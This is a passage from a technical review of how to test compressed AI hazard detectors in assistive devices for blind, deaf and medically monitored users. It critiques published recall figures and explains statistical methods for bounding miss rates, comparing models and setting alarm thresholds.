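| Doorway | 0.79 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Potted plant | 0.68 | 0.75 | 38 |

Altogether the network missed about 114 of the 600, or 19 per cent. This is close to a miss rate per encounter, but Akarma and colleagues do not say how many pictures made up an encounter, or whether they counted detections that came too late to help. They report false positives per 100 "negative instances", from 1.7 for people to 7.5 for plants. To convert these rates to false alarms per hour, one would need to know how many negative instances occur in an hour of walking.

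The team also used these 600 encounters to set the detection threshold. This fits the threshold to the peculiarities of one collection, so the network would probably do somewhat worse on new encounters. The difference is likely to be small if the team tuned a single threshold, and larger if they tuned one for each class.

To measure the cost of quantisation, they ran the full-precision network on the same encounters and compared the F1 scores. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

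F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The 8-bit network's F1 score averaged 0.82 over the five classes, about 1.5 points less than the original's. Akarma and colleagues do not break this loss down by class, and it could all come from a single class falling 7.5 points. The score for potted plants, for example, could have dropped from about 0.79 to 0.71 while the other four stayed the same. Since F1 combines misses and false alarms, the loss of recall is also unknown.

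The reported recall of 0.79 for doorways is hard to explain. The developers did not train the network further after its pretraining on COCO, a public collection of photographs. COCO's released labels cover 80 kinds of object, including people, chairs, dining tables and potted plants, but not doors. A network of this type can return only the labels it learned, so an unmodified one could not have reported a doorway. Perhaps the cane's software treated some other label as a doorway, or the published description leaves out a step. Without an explanation, the doorway figure is not usable evidence about the network. Excluding it raises the average recall only from 0.81 to 0.815.

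The researchers also ran 30 trials in each of three indoor scenarios and counted how often the user avoided the obstacle.

| Scenario | Avoided | 95% interval | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered corridor | 28 of 30 | 79–98% | 1.1 s |
| Elevated hazard | 26 of 30 | 70–95% | 1.4 s |
| Moving pedestrian | 24 of 30 | 63–91% | 1.8 s |

A trial could succeed without the network detecting anything, because the distance sensor drives the vibration by itself and a person holding a cane may touch the obstacle first. Akarma and colleagues did not repeat the trials with only the camera or only the distance sensor, and they list this comparison as future work. The failure rates of 7, 13 and 20 per cent therefore measure the combined performance of the whole aid and its user.

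The reaction times are hard to reconcile with the cane's design. The vibration starts when an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, and a person walking at the assumed 1.2 metres per second would reach it in 1.25 seconds. The mean reaction time was longer than that in two of the three scenarios. Either the participants walked more slowly, or they often heard a spoken warning first, or the researchers, who do not define the starting point, started timing before the vibration began.

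It is also unclear how the camera could capture an elevated hazard. It points about 45 degrees downwards and has a 62-degree field of view. If the tilt is measured from the horizontal, the top edge of the picture is at least 14 degrees below the horizontal, so an object at head height never enters the picture.

Akarma and colleagues observed that narrow obstacles sometimes fell outside the distance sensor's beam. They also observed that fast sweeps of the cane blurred the pictures, which can push a score below the 0.50 threshold. Experienced cane users sweep constantly. The twelve blindfolded people in the usability study rated their sense of safety at 4.2 out of 5. They lacked practised cane technique, so they may have avoided fewer obstacles than blind people would, but they may also have walked more slowly and carefully. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

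### Street obstacles on a smartphone

In *Real-Time Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation on Smartphones*, Zandi, Nami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each compression step separately. They trained YOLOv8n, a compact detector, to recognise 18 kinds of street object, including stairs, poles, manholes and vehicles. The test set had 1,152 photographs containing 1,728 labelled objects. The times in the table are for a mid-range phone without hardware acceleration.

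| Version | Recall per object | Precision | Time per picture (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0.94 |
| 8-bit | 0.790 | 0.898 | 0.55 |
| 8-bit with early exit | 0.810 | 0.877 | 0.48 |
| Pruned, 32-bit | 0.562 | 0.839 | 0.88 |
| Pruned, 8-bit | 0.555 | 0.831 | 0.39 |

Early exit adds output layers partway through the network, which can stop computing once one of them gives a confident answer. These layers make the model larger, but less of it has to run for an easy picture.

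Pruning increased missed detections by far the most. The researchers halved the number of channels in one layer of each block, keeping those with the largest weights. This removed only 16 per cent of the network's parameters, but the share of missed objects tripled, from 14.5 to 43.8 per cent, while precision hardly changed. They don't report retraining the network after pruning, which might have recovered some of the lost detections. They advise against pruning for this purpose and recommend the 8-bit version with early exit, which misses 19 per cent of objects.

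Rounding to 8 bits probably explains little of the quantised model's loss. The 16-bit version lost almost as much recall, and 16-bit numbers barely changed the results of the YOLO12 detectors that Karimov and colleagues tested. A different threshold may explain part of the loss, because the validation software normally picks the threshold that gives each version the best average F1 on the test pictures. Precision rose as recall fell, as it would with a stricter threshold. Mean average precision, which does not depend on one threshold, fell only from 0.727 to 0.707.

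The researchers measured recall on a server's graphics card and used the phone only to measure speed. The deployed model's recall is therefore unknown, and it also depends on the confidence threshold, which users can change in the app's settings. The 8-bit version stores its weights as integers but calculates with 32-bit numbers between layers, so the result may not carry over to a microcontroller that uses integers throughout.

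The researchers also don't give recall for each kind of obstacle. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, it contains about 56 staircases and 11 bicycles. The detector could miss most of either without much effect on the overall result for 1,728 objects.

The same recall per object is also consistent with a wide range of miss rates per encounter. At just under half a second per picture, the app takes about seven pictures of an obstacle five metres ahead before the walker reaches it. If the app had an independent 0.19 probability of missing the obstacle in each picture, it would miss it in all seven in 0.19^7 of encounters, or about one in 110,000. If it missed the same 19 per cent of obstacles in every picture, the miss rate per encounter would be 19 per cent. Finding the real rate between these extremes requires a test that follows whole encounters.

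An app has fewer chances to detect a moving hazard. A bicycle travelling at 15 kilometres an hour and a person walking towards it close the gap between them by 2.8 metres every half second. If the bicycle first comes into view at five metres, an app that checks every half second has one or two chances to detect it.

### Steps, stairs and drop-offs

A step down is dangerous to a blind walker and hard for a sensor to detect. In their survey of navigation aids, Zandi and colleagues describe a waist belt, built by Silva and Wimalaratne, that detected 98 per cent of obstacles in front of the user but only 67 per cent of drop-offs. The survey attributes the shortfall to the belt's wide ultrasonic beams, so compression did not cause it.

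Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Small yet Assistive*, trained a small vision-language model, a network that describes pictures in words, for people with low vision. They report coverage of 5 per cent for step changes and 66 per cent for moving hazards, and treat both as gaps in detection. But these figures are the shares of 458 test descriptions that contained a suitable keyword, whatever the video showed, so they do not measure recall. If 5 per cent of the videos had a step in them, a perfect model would score 5 per cent, but a model that mentioned steps only in the wrong videos could get the same score.

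The other results show that a description can contain the expected keywords and still be inaccurate. Every description from the final model gave a distance and a direction, but a second language model gave them an average accuracy score of 2.42 on a scale of 1 to 10. One stage of the training had awarded points for words such as "left" and "ahead", up to three per description.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the low figure for steps on their training videos, which rarely show stairs or kerbs. This is plausible, but the keyword count cannot confirm it. A proper test would need videos labelled for steps, to count how many steps the model failed to mention.

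The phone version is heavily compressed. It stores most of the language network at about 4.5 bits per weight, part of it at 5 bits and the image-processing component at 16. Processing one picture takes 27 seconds on a mid-range phone, long enough for a person to walk more than 30 metres. The researchers report no separate quality score for this version. They write only "same weights" in their table, although quantisation changes the weights. Twenty sighted people who watched five demonstration videos rated the accuracy of the hazard alerts at 3.5 out of 5, the lowest of their five ratings. Choudhary and colleagues warn that the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate independently.

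Valls and Sanchez-Riera (2026), in *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision*, measured recall by type of hazard. They collected over 800 street pictures from 20 cities, and people labelled the hazards in each. Four vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether steps or changes in ground level were visible on the path. The table gives the results per picture for Qwen-VL, the best of the four overall.

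| Hazard | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Construction | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Damaged, wet or sloping surface | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Path outside a pavement | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Crossings | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Obstacles | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Vehicles | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Crowds | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

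Stairs had the highest accuracy and nearly the lowest recall. The published rates imply that only about 3 per cent of the pictures showed stairs, or some 25 in all. Qwen-VL found about five of these and reported stairs in roughly as many pictures without them as it should have found in total. A program that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of 97 per cent and missed every staircase. (With so few examples, the recall of 0.20 is itself uncertain, and some pictures may show the same stairs, because the researchers took 20 from each walk.)

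High recall can be just as misleading. ViLT, an older model in the same test, had the best overall recall at 0.87, but it also answered "yes" to 96 per cent of the questions about absent hazards.

Valls and Sanchez-Riera turn the answers into a risk score for each picture, so that a route planner can avoid dangerous streets. Construction, bad surfaces and paths outside a pavement each have a weight of 1. Crossings, stairs and obstacles each have a weight of 0.6, and crowds and vehicles each have 0.3. Each "yes" adds the hazard's weight, and each "no" subtracts an eighth of that weight. The software then divides the result by 5.4, the sum of all eight weights. A street segment gets the score of its worst picture.

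If stairs are the only hazard on a street and the model answers all eight questions correctly, the "yes" for stairs adds 0.6 to the risk score. The seven "no" answers subtract an eighth of their combined weight of 4.8, which is also 0.6, so the score is 0. A street with only construction scores (1 − 4.4/8) / 5.4 = 0.08. The map marks scores up to 0.15 as safe, so it would route a blind walker past either hazard.

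InstructBLIP, a third model, missed two thirds of all hazards, yet its risk scores had the smallest average error, 0.12 compared with 0.14 for Qwen-VL. This is partly because one missed hazard changes the score so little. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that a model misses few hazards.

Valls and Sanchez-Riera do not mention compression and did not test the maps with users. Their figures show that a large general-purpose model can have poor recall on stairs and construction even without compression.

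### Sirens and alarms

Tests with deaf users began several years ago. SoundWatch, a smartwatch app that names sounds and vibrates, dates from 2020. Jain, Ngo and colleagues tested it on 540 recordings of 20 kinds of sound (*SoundWatch*, 2022). They made the recordings with the watch's microphone in homes, in offices and outdoors, at 5, 10 and 15 feet from each sound. For sounds hard to produce, such as a fire alarm, they played videos through a loudspeaker.

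The app's quantised network, VGG-lite, classified 81.2 per cent of the recordings correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for the full network on a more powerful computer. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent in homes and 86.4 per cent in offices but only 71.2 per cent outdoors, where background noise interfered and where deaf pedestrians need to know about horns and sirens.

In a test limited to ten important sounds, the network recognised 88.9 per cent of the sirens and 77.8 per cent of the alarm clocks. If the recordings were evenly divided among the sounds, there were 27 of each, so the network missed three sirens and six alarm clocks. These rates are per recording, whereas in use the app classifies one second of sound at a time and alerts the wearer only if the sound reaches 45 decibels and the network's confidence is at least 50 per cent.

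VGG-lite was also slow, taking 3.4 seconds to classify a sound on the watch. An ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 47 metres in that time. On a paired phone, VGG-lite took 0.6 seconds. The fastest network in the comparison took only a quarter of a second on the watch but classified 26.5 per cent of the recordings correctly. Even after quantisation, VGG-lite took up 282 megabytes, far more than a microcontroller can store.

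Eight deaf or hard-of-hearing people then tried the app for 90 minutes in a lounge, an office and outdoors on a university campus. They liked having it, but the wrong labels worried them, particularly outdoors. They wanted the shortest possible delay for urgent sounds such as car horns, but preferred accuracy for everyday sounds. These sessions collected opinions, so the only miss rates come from the recordings.

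Apple and Google have since added sound recognition to their phone systems, as Jain and colleagues note. A newer research device, Chin and colleagues' wrist unit, scored higher than SoundWatch on its own hardware. But its score also covers human voices, so it does not show that the unit would miss fewer sirens in traffic.

### Seizures and irregular heart rhythms

In the NightWatch study, Krom and colleagues counted each seizure once, and the unit on the leg missed 34 per cent of those that the unit on the arm detected. This figure excludes seizures that both units missed, so the leg unit's true miss rate could be higher. NightWatch also appears not to use a neural network.

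Cinotti and colleagues tested a compressed network for detecting irregular heart rhythms. It was 98 per cent accurate on replayed recordings, but that could still mean frequent false alarms. A wearer produces about 1,100 sequences of heartbeats a day, each lasting 78 seconds. If the network wrongly flagged 2 per cent of normal sequences, it would send a physician 22 needless electrocardiograms a day for one healthy wearer.

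The real number of false alarms could be much lower or higher, because the 2 per cent also includes missed fibrillation, and recordings made for research may be cleaner than signals from a moving wearer. Software could also wait for several positive sequences in a row, which would remove many false alarms but miss short episodes.

### How many aids have blind people tested?

Zandi and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the smartphone detector paper, surveyed 108 studies and compared 22 complete navigation aids in detail. They searched the text of each source for words about participants and user studies. For five of the 22 aids, they found tests with people confirmed to be blind or have low vision. A sixth aid had a pilot test with one person, whose sight the source does not describe.

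The five tests had between 4 and 36 participants, with a median of 12. Of the 82 participants, 58 were blind or had low vision and 21 were sighted people in blindfolds. In the four-person test, only one participant had a visual impairment. Two tests used no sighted substitutes. Bai and colleagues tested their glasses with 20 people in 2019, and Gao and colleagues tested theirs with 12 people over seven months in 2025. Gao's team reported that users avoided every collision. According to the survey, this perfect score probably reflects controlled conditions.

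A keyword search can miss a test that a paper describes in unusual terms, and the authors picked the 22 aids as representative examples, not at random. Five in 22 is therefore a rough estimate for the field. Adding the four recent systems for blind and low-vision people discussed above would not raise that share. Blindfolded people tried the smart cane, sighted people rated videos of the description model, and the smartphone detector and the risk maps had no user test.

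Tests with users also reveal problems that recordings cannot. In crowded places, several motors on Silva and Wimalaratne's belt vibrated at once, and wearers could not tell what the signals meant. Each of those warnings would have counted as a success in a test that measured only obstacle detection.

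## How many test encounters does it take to bound the miss rate?

A detector can miss nothing in a test and still miss hazards in use. If its true miss rate is p and the test has n independent encounters, the probability that it catches every hazard is (1 − p)^n. A detector with a 1 per cent miss rate therefore has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect result on 100 encounters.

To bound the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence, testers need so many encounters that a detector at the limit would achieve a perfect result only 5 per cent of the time:

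(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Bounding the miss rate at 1 per cent takes 299 encounters without a miss, and bounding it at 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. When the limit p is small, the number needed is close to 3/p.

If the detector misses one of the 299 encounters, the test no longer supports the claim. The calculation must then include results with one miss as well as perfect ones:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

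With p = 0.01, this takes 473 encounters. Each further miss adds about 150.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed for a limit of 1% | For a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

Testers have to pick a row before they start. If they plan 299 encounters but extend the test to 473 after a miss, the detector gets a second chance to pass, and one with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

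The shortest test also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. It has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test that allows up to three misses in 773 encounters.

For k misses in n encounters, the exact binomial interval contains every miss rate consistent with the result. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more misses would have that probability. The smart cane failed in 6 of 30 trials with moving pedestrians, which gives an interval from 7.7 to 38.6 per cent. Akarma and colleagues used the Wilson method, an approximation that gives a slightly narrower interval.

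A separate claim for each kind of hazard needs a separate set of encounters. Five kinds at 299 encounters each require 1,495 in all. To have 95 per cent confidence that all five claims hold, a simple method is to test each at 99 per cent, which takes 459 encounters per kind and 2,295 in all.

### Why frames and repeated walks count for less

All these numbers are based on the assumption that encounters are independent. Successive pictures of one branch are so alike that they count as a single encounter, but separate encounters can depend on each other too. A tester who walks one route 50 times meets the same signs and trees every time, and 50 sirens recorded in one afternoon share a street, a microphone and the weather.

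Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two encounters in the same group. Dividing the number of encounters by D gives the effective sample size. With 600 encounters in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the effective sample size is about 102. If the detector missed none of the 600 encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate would be roughly 2.9 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if the encounters were independent.

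Even a correlation of 0.1 can reflect large differences between walks. It would arise, for example, if a detector missed 0.5 per cent of hazards on half of the walks and 19.5 per cent on the other half, perhaps because those walks took place at dusk.

Adding more encounters on the same twelve walks hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of walks divided by ρ, which is 120 here. If testers instead spread the 600 encounters over 120 walks, with five on each, the design effect falls to 1.4 and the effective sample size rises to 429.

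The correlation is hard to estimate from a dozen walks. If the detector misses nothing, the correlation cannot be estimated from those walks because the results do not vary. The value then has to come from earlier tests or a cautious guess.

Kaur and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap on their 50 captures of seven cucumbers. This method draws seven cucumbers at random with replacement, takes all the captures of each and recalculates the average error. Repeating this 10,000 times gives an interval that reflects the differences between cucumbers. The same method would work for walks, but not if the test had no misses, because every redrawn sample would also have none.

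### Comparing the original with the deployed model

Developers also need to know whether the deployed model misses more than the original. They can find out with fewer encounters if they replay the same recordings through both, because the difficult cases are then the same for both. Let b be the number of encounters that only the original catches and c the number that only the deployed model catches. If the two had equal miss rates, either model would be equally likely to be the one that missed in each disagreement. McNemar's test gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did.

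For example, in a test of 500 encounters, the original model catches 15 that the deployed model misses, and the deployed model catches 5 that the original misses. If the two models were equally likely to miss an encounter, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 4.1 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the net loss of ten encounters.

With only 100 encounters, b might be 4 and c might be 1. The probability is now 37.5 per cent, and a report could truthfully state that it found no significant difference. Yet the measured miss rate has risen by three percentage points, and the true rise could be larger. An approximate upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

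(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 6.6 points here (the approximation is rough with so few disagreements). The test was simply too small to detect a loss of that size.

A non-inferiority test is more useful. The developers decide in advance on a margin, the largest rise in the miss rate that they would accept, and the deployed model passes only if the upper confidence limit on the rise is below the margin. In the earlier example with 1,000 hazards, where the compressed model lost 30 detections and gained 30, the upper limit is 1.3 percentage points, so the model would pass with a margin of two points and fail with a margin of one.

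If the models disagree on 6 per cent of encounters and are equally good, about 930 encounters give an 80 per cent chance of passing with a two-point margin. A one-point margin takes about 3,700. Testing the models on different encounters would take about 2,800 for each model even with the two-point margin, assuming a recall of 0.90.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. If b is 200 and c is 140 on 20,000 encounters, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the upper limit on the loss is less than half a point. Whether half a point is acceptable depends on the original miss rate. It adds a twentieth to a rate of 10 per cent but doubles a rate of 0.5 per cent. Losses within the margin can also accumulate. If each of five software updates loses one point against the previous version, the device ends up five points worse, so developers should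 compare every update with the same fixed reference.

McNemar's test, like the binomial bounds, needs independent encounters. For grouped data, Kaur and colleagues used a permutation test that reverses the sign of the difference for all captures of the same cucumber together. When they converted their detector to 16-bit numbers on a more powerful board, the mean length error rose by 0.061 centimetres, which was not significant (p = 0.11). The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the rise, 0.137 centimetres, is more informative because a grower can compare it with the accuracy that grading requires.

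### Choosing the best of many candidates

An architecture search adds a bias that has nothing to do with the networks themselves. Imagine 100 candidates, each with a true recall of exactly 0.90, tested on 500 encounters. The standard error of each measured recall is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.0134

If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of 100 roughly normal scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring candidate therefore scores about 0.934, even though it is no better than the rest. It misses 6.6 per cent of hazards in the test but will miss 10 per cent in use.

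Candidates tested on the same encounters usually miss many of the same ones, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between scores is r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). The winner scores about 0.924 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.911 with 0.9. But if the shared test set happens to be easy, every candidate will score too high, and comparing them won't reveal it.

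In a real search the candidates differ, and the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from luck. If true recalls vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and errors are independent, the best of 100 candidates scores about 0.942 on 500 encounters. Its true recall is about 0.915 on average, so nearly two thirds of its apparent advantage over the average candidate is luck.

Choosing a detector from many candidates by its test results also undermines the zero-miss bound. Each candidate with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of missing none of 299 encounters. Among 100 such candidates with independent errors, about five will do so on average, and at least one almost certainly will.

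The remedy is to test the winning candidate on encounters that played no part in training, pruning, the search or the choice of threshold. If it fails and the team returns to the search, the team needs new encounters to test the next candidate.

In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) used separate examples for each step of pruning and testing language models that classify text. They normally used 1,024 examples to decide which weights to remove and another 1,024 to choose among the pruned versions. They then froze the chosen model, set its threshold on 1,024 new examples and tested it on at least 5,000 more. Developers of a wearable rarely have that many recorded hazards, so they may have to compare fewer candidates and save their encounters for the final test.

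### Setting the alarm threshold by conformal risk control

The alarm threshold also comes from data, and a method called conformal risk control attaches a guarantee to the choice. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any bounded error measure that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For a warning device, each encounter counts as 1 if the device misses it and 0 if not. The developers run the finished detector on n encounters that they have set aside for this purpose. R is the share it misses at a given threshold, and α is the target miss rate. They choose the highest threshold for which

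(n/(n + 1)) R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 encounters and a target of 5 per cent, this becomes (misses + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05, so at most 24 misses are allowed. (Papers on the method call these encounters calibration data. They are not the samples that engineers use to calibrate the ranges of a quantised network.)

The extra 1 stands for the next encounter, which the formula treats as a miss because nobody knows its outcome yet. Put that encounter together with the other 500. At the chosen threshold, the detector misses at most 25 of the 501. If the future encounter is equally likely to be any of them, its chance of being among the misses is at most 25/501, or just under 5 per cent. (Strictly, the threshold depends on which 500 the developers happened to have. The full proof deals with this by comparing it with the threshold that all 501 would give.)

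"Equally likely" expresses the method's main assumption, exchangeability, which means that swapping the future encounter with a recorded one would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if the developers recorded in summer and the user walks in winter, or if a year of wear has dulled the microphone. It also fails if the 500 encounters come from ten walks, because a hazard on a new walk is not interchangeable with the recorded ones. In that case, the developers can treat each walk as one unit and R as the average share of hazards missed per walk. A target of 5 per cent then needs at least 19 walks, since 1/(n + 1) must not exceed 0.05, where n is the number of walks.

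Angelopoulos and colleagues also require that a lower threshold never causes additional misses. The software around the network can break this requirement, even when the network outputs a single score. If a device stays silent for five seconds after each warning, a lower threshold may trigger a false alarm just before a real hazard and suppress the warning for that hazard. The guarantee then fails unless the developers count each encounter's worst result at the chosen threshold or any lower one.

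#### An average, not a promise for each device

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, stress that the guarantee holds on average over all the sets of recordings that developers might have collected, not for every set. With 500 encounters and 24 misses, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold exceeds 5 per cent in 47 per cent of cases, and its standard deviation is about one percentage point. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, developers can allow only 16 misses.

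This also explains why conformal risk control seems to need so little data. It can meet a target of 1 per cent with 99 encounters, provided the threshold is low enough to catch them all, whereas the binomial bound requires 299. The true miss rate would still be above 1 per cent after 37 per cent of such calibrations.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard. A device could miss 2 per cent of common obstacles and 32 per cent of branches and still meet a 5 per cent target, if branches make up a tenth of the encounters. Setting the threshold using branches alone prevents this, but with 50 recorded branches the formula allows only one miss.

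In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) measured how many false positives a detector produces when its threshold is set to limit missed nodules. They set the threshold to find, on average, 90 per cent of the lung nodules in each CT scan, and repeated the procedure for 10,000 random splits of the data. For nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked, the detector found 91 per cent, with 2.25 false positives per scan. When the set included nodules that only one radiologist had marked, the detection rate was still 91 per cent, but false positives rose to 118 per scan. On that same set, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 1.7 false positives per scan but found only 71 per cent of the nodules.

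#### Thresholds for fog and darkness

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied the method to YOLOv8x, a large object detector, using photographs taken from roads. The detector was neither compressed nor part of a wearable. They aimed to miss at most 20 per cent of the objects in an image on average, and kept near-duplicate pictures together when splitting the data.

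| Test pictures | Pictures used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | All weather conditions together | 25.1% | Not stated |
| Fog, rain, snow and sand, each separately | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not stated |
| Night | The same conditions | Within the 20% target | 43–117 |

A single threshold for all weather failed to meet the target in fog in 98 per cent of 200 random splits, because foggy pictures are not exchangeable with the mix of pictures from all conditions. Separate thresholds for each condition restored the guarantee, but at night they produced so many false alarms that a similar setting would make a warning device useless. They also require the device to recognise the conditions, and the researchers tried to identify fog from the camera alone but failed.

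No threshold could have met a much stricter target, because the detector produced no usable box for 11 to 18 per cent of the objects even at a score threshold of 0.001. In such a case developers need a better detector or another sensor.

Taylor and colleagues also propose letting the user state directly how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a detection if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 per cent for λ = 10. In fog, however, 17 per cent of the detections near that cut-off were real, so the estimated probabilities were too low. The researchers had not yet combined this rule with a guarantee on misses.

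#### Why the scores must come from the deployed model

Compression can shift a detector's scores, so developers should set the threshold using scores from the deployed model. Shihab and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for any pruned model, however poor, if developers freeze the model before they touch the threshold-setting data. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) contains a similar result for quantised scores in language models. Recalculating the threshold from the quantised scores preserves the full guarantee, while keeping the old threshold weakens it by a limited amount that depends on how many scores lie close to the threshold. For embedded detectors, the size of the shift still has to be measured. According to *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), nobody had studied whether the confidence scores of a small network trained to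 imitate a larger one stay reliable after 8-bit quantisation.

A calibrated guarantee depends on the whole processing chain, including how many pictures the software processes at once. Taylor and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Andéol and colleagues, whose method also enlarges each box until it covers the object, but their boxes needed much less enlargement than the published ones. The likely cause was code that misplaced the boxes when it processed several pictures at once. In a small trial, processing eight pictures at a time instead of one raised the average enlargement from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The published guarantee still held because calibration and testing used the same misplaced boxes. If the developers had calibrated with one picture at a time and deployed the system with eight, the guarantee would have failed.

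Recalibration cannot restore information that compression has destroyed. Shihab and colleagues removed half the weights of a language model with a standard pruning method. The pruned model's answers still included the right category 90 per cent of the time, as intended, but only by listing about 10 of the 14 possible categories on average. A badly compressed hazard detector would similarly meet its target by warning almost constantly.

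### Hazards too rare to wait for

If overhanging branches make up 2 per cent of a blind walker's encounters, testers who sample at random must record about 15,000 encounters to collect 299 with branches. They can avoid this in several ways, but each replaces some of the data with an assumption.

In stratified sampling, testers decide in advance how many encounters of each kind to seek out, then weight the miss rate for each kind by how common it is in use. Suppose the detector misses 14 of 700 everyday obstacles and 30 of 300 branches, and branches make up 2 per cent of encounters in use. The raw miss rate is 4.4 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 10% = 2.2 per cent. This estimate assumes that the 2 per cent share is right and that the branches in the test resemble those the user will meet. Testers should also report the 10 per cent miss rate for branches separately.

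Testers can also stage encounters, with a foam branch across a path or a siren played through a loudspeaker. This assumes that a staged hazard is as hard to detect as a real one, but a foam branch against a plain wall may be much easier to detect than a real branch against a hedge. Testers can check the assumption by staging some of the hazards they have also recorded in the street and comparing the miss rates.

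Simulation can produce thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the resulting miss rate is accurate only if the network reacts to artificial images or sounds as it does to real ones. A small set of real encounters, each with a simulated copy, can be used to correct the estimate. If the detector misses 4 per cent of 10,000 simulated encounters, and in 200 matched pairs it misses 9 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the copies, the corrected miss rate is 4 + (9 − 5) = 8 per cent. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the 200 pairs, so the 10,000 simulations tighten the bound less than 10,000 real encounters would. Simulations are more useful for finding conditions in which the detector fails.

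Existing recordings that do not match expected use can be worth reweighting. Each encounter gets a weight w, the share of its condition in use divided by its share in the test. If a test has 540 encounters by day and 60 at night, but the user walks equally often in both, the weights are 0.56 and 5. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is 216 here instead of 600, because the 60 night encounters now determine half the result. Reweighting assumes that encounters within each condition resemble those in use, and no weight can make up for a condition that the test left out.

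### Bayesian estimates and what they assume

Prior knowledge may reduce the number of encounters needed. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each miss rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. The choice of prior matters most when the test produces no misses. If there are none, a uniform prior, which treats all miss rates as equally plausible, requires 298 encounters to reach 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, requires only about 190 because it gives very low miss rates more weight from the start.

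In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn that both defaults can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, such as a confidence θ that the miss rate is no more than a small value ε. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

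For a test without misses, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the statement allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the required limit p, where a perfect test result is most likely among the unacceptable rates. The confidence that the miss rate meets the limit after n encounters is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

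With ε = 0.1 per cent and p = 1 per cent, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes the following numbers of encounters:

| Prior confidence θ that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The reduction in test encounters is only as well justified as θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how developers built, trained and verified the network. Evidence about the original network supports θ for a compressed version only if something connects the two, such as a replay test or a proof that their scores stay close.

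A single miss removes all guaranteed confidence, because the least favourable prior can place the probability θ on a miss rate of zero, which the miss disproves. Assessors can avoid this by also assuming that no detector of this kind misses fewer than, say, one hazard in 10,000. If θ is 90 per cent, a test with one miss then needs 539 encounters, compared with 83 for a test with no misses.

Zhao and colleagues write about individual demands on a network, such as single camera images. For a warning device, the demand should be a whole encounter, because the published theorems assume independent trials. The theorems also assume a fixed model and constant conditions of use. After a software update, or when a user moves from a village to a city, the earlier encounters no longer count in full.

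## How does a miss rate become an estimate of harm?

A miss rate of 10 per cent could mean one injury in a lifetime or one a year, depending on how many hazards the user meets and what happens after a miss. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

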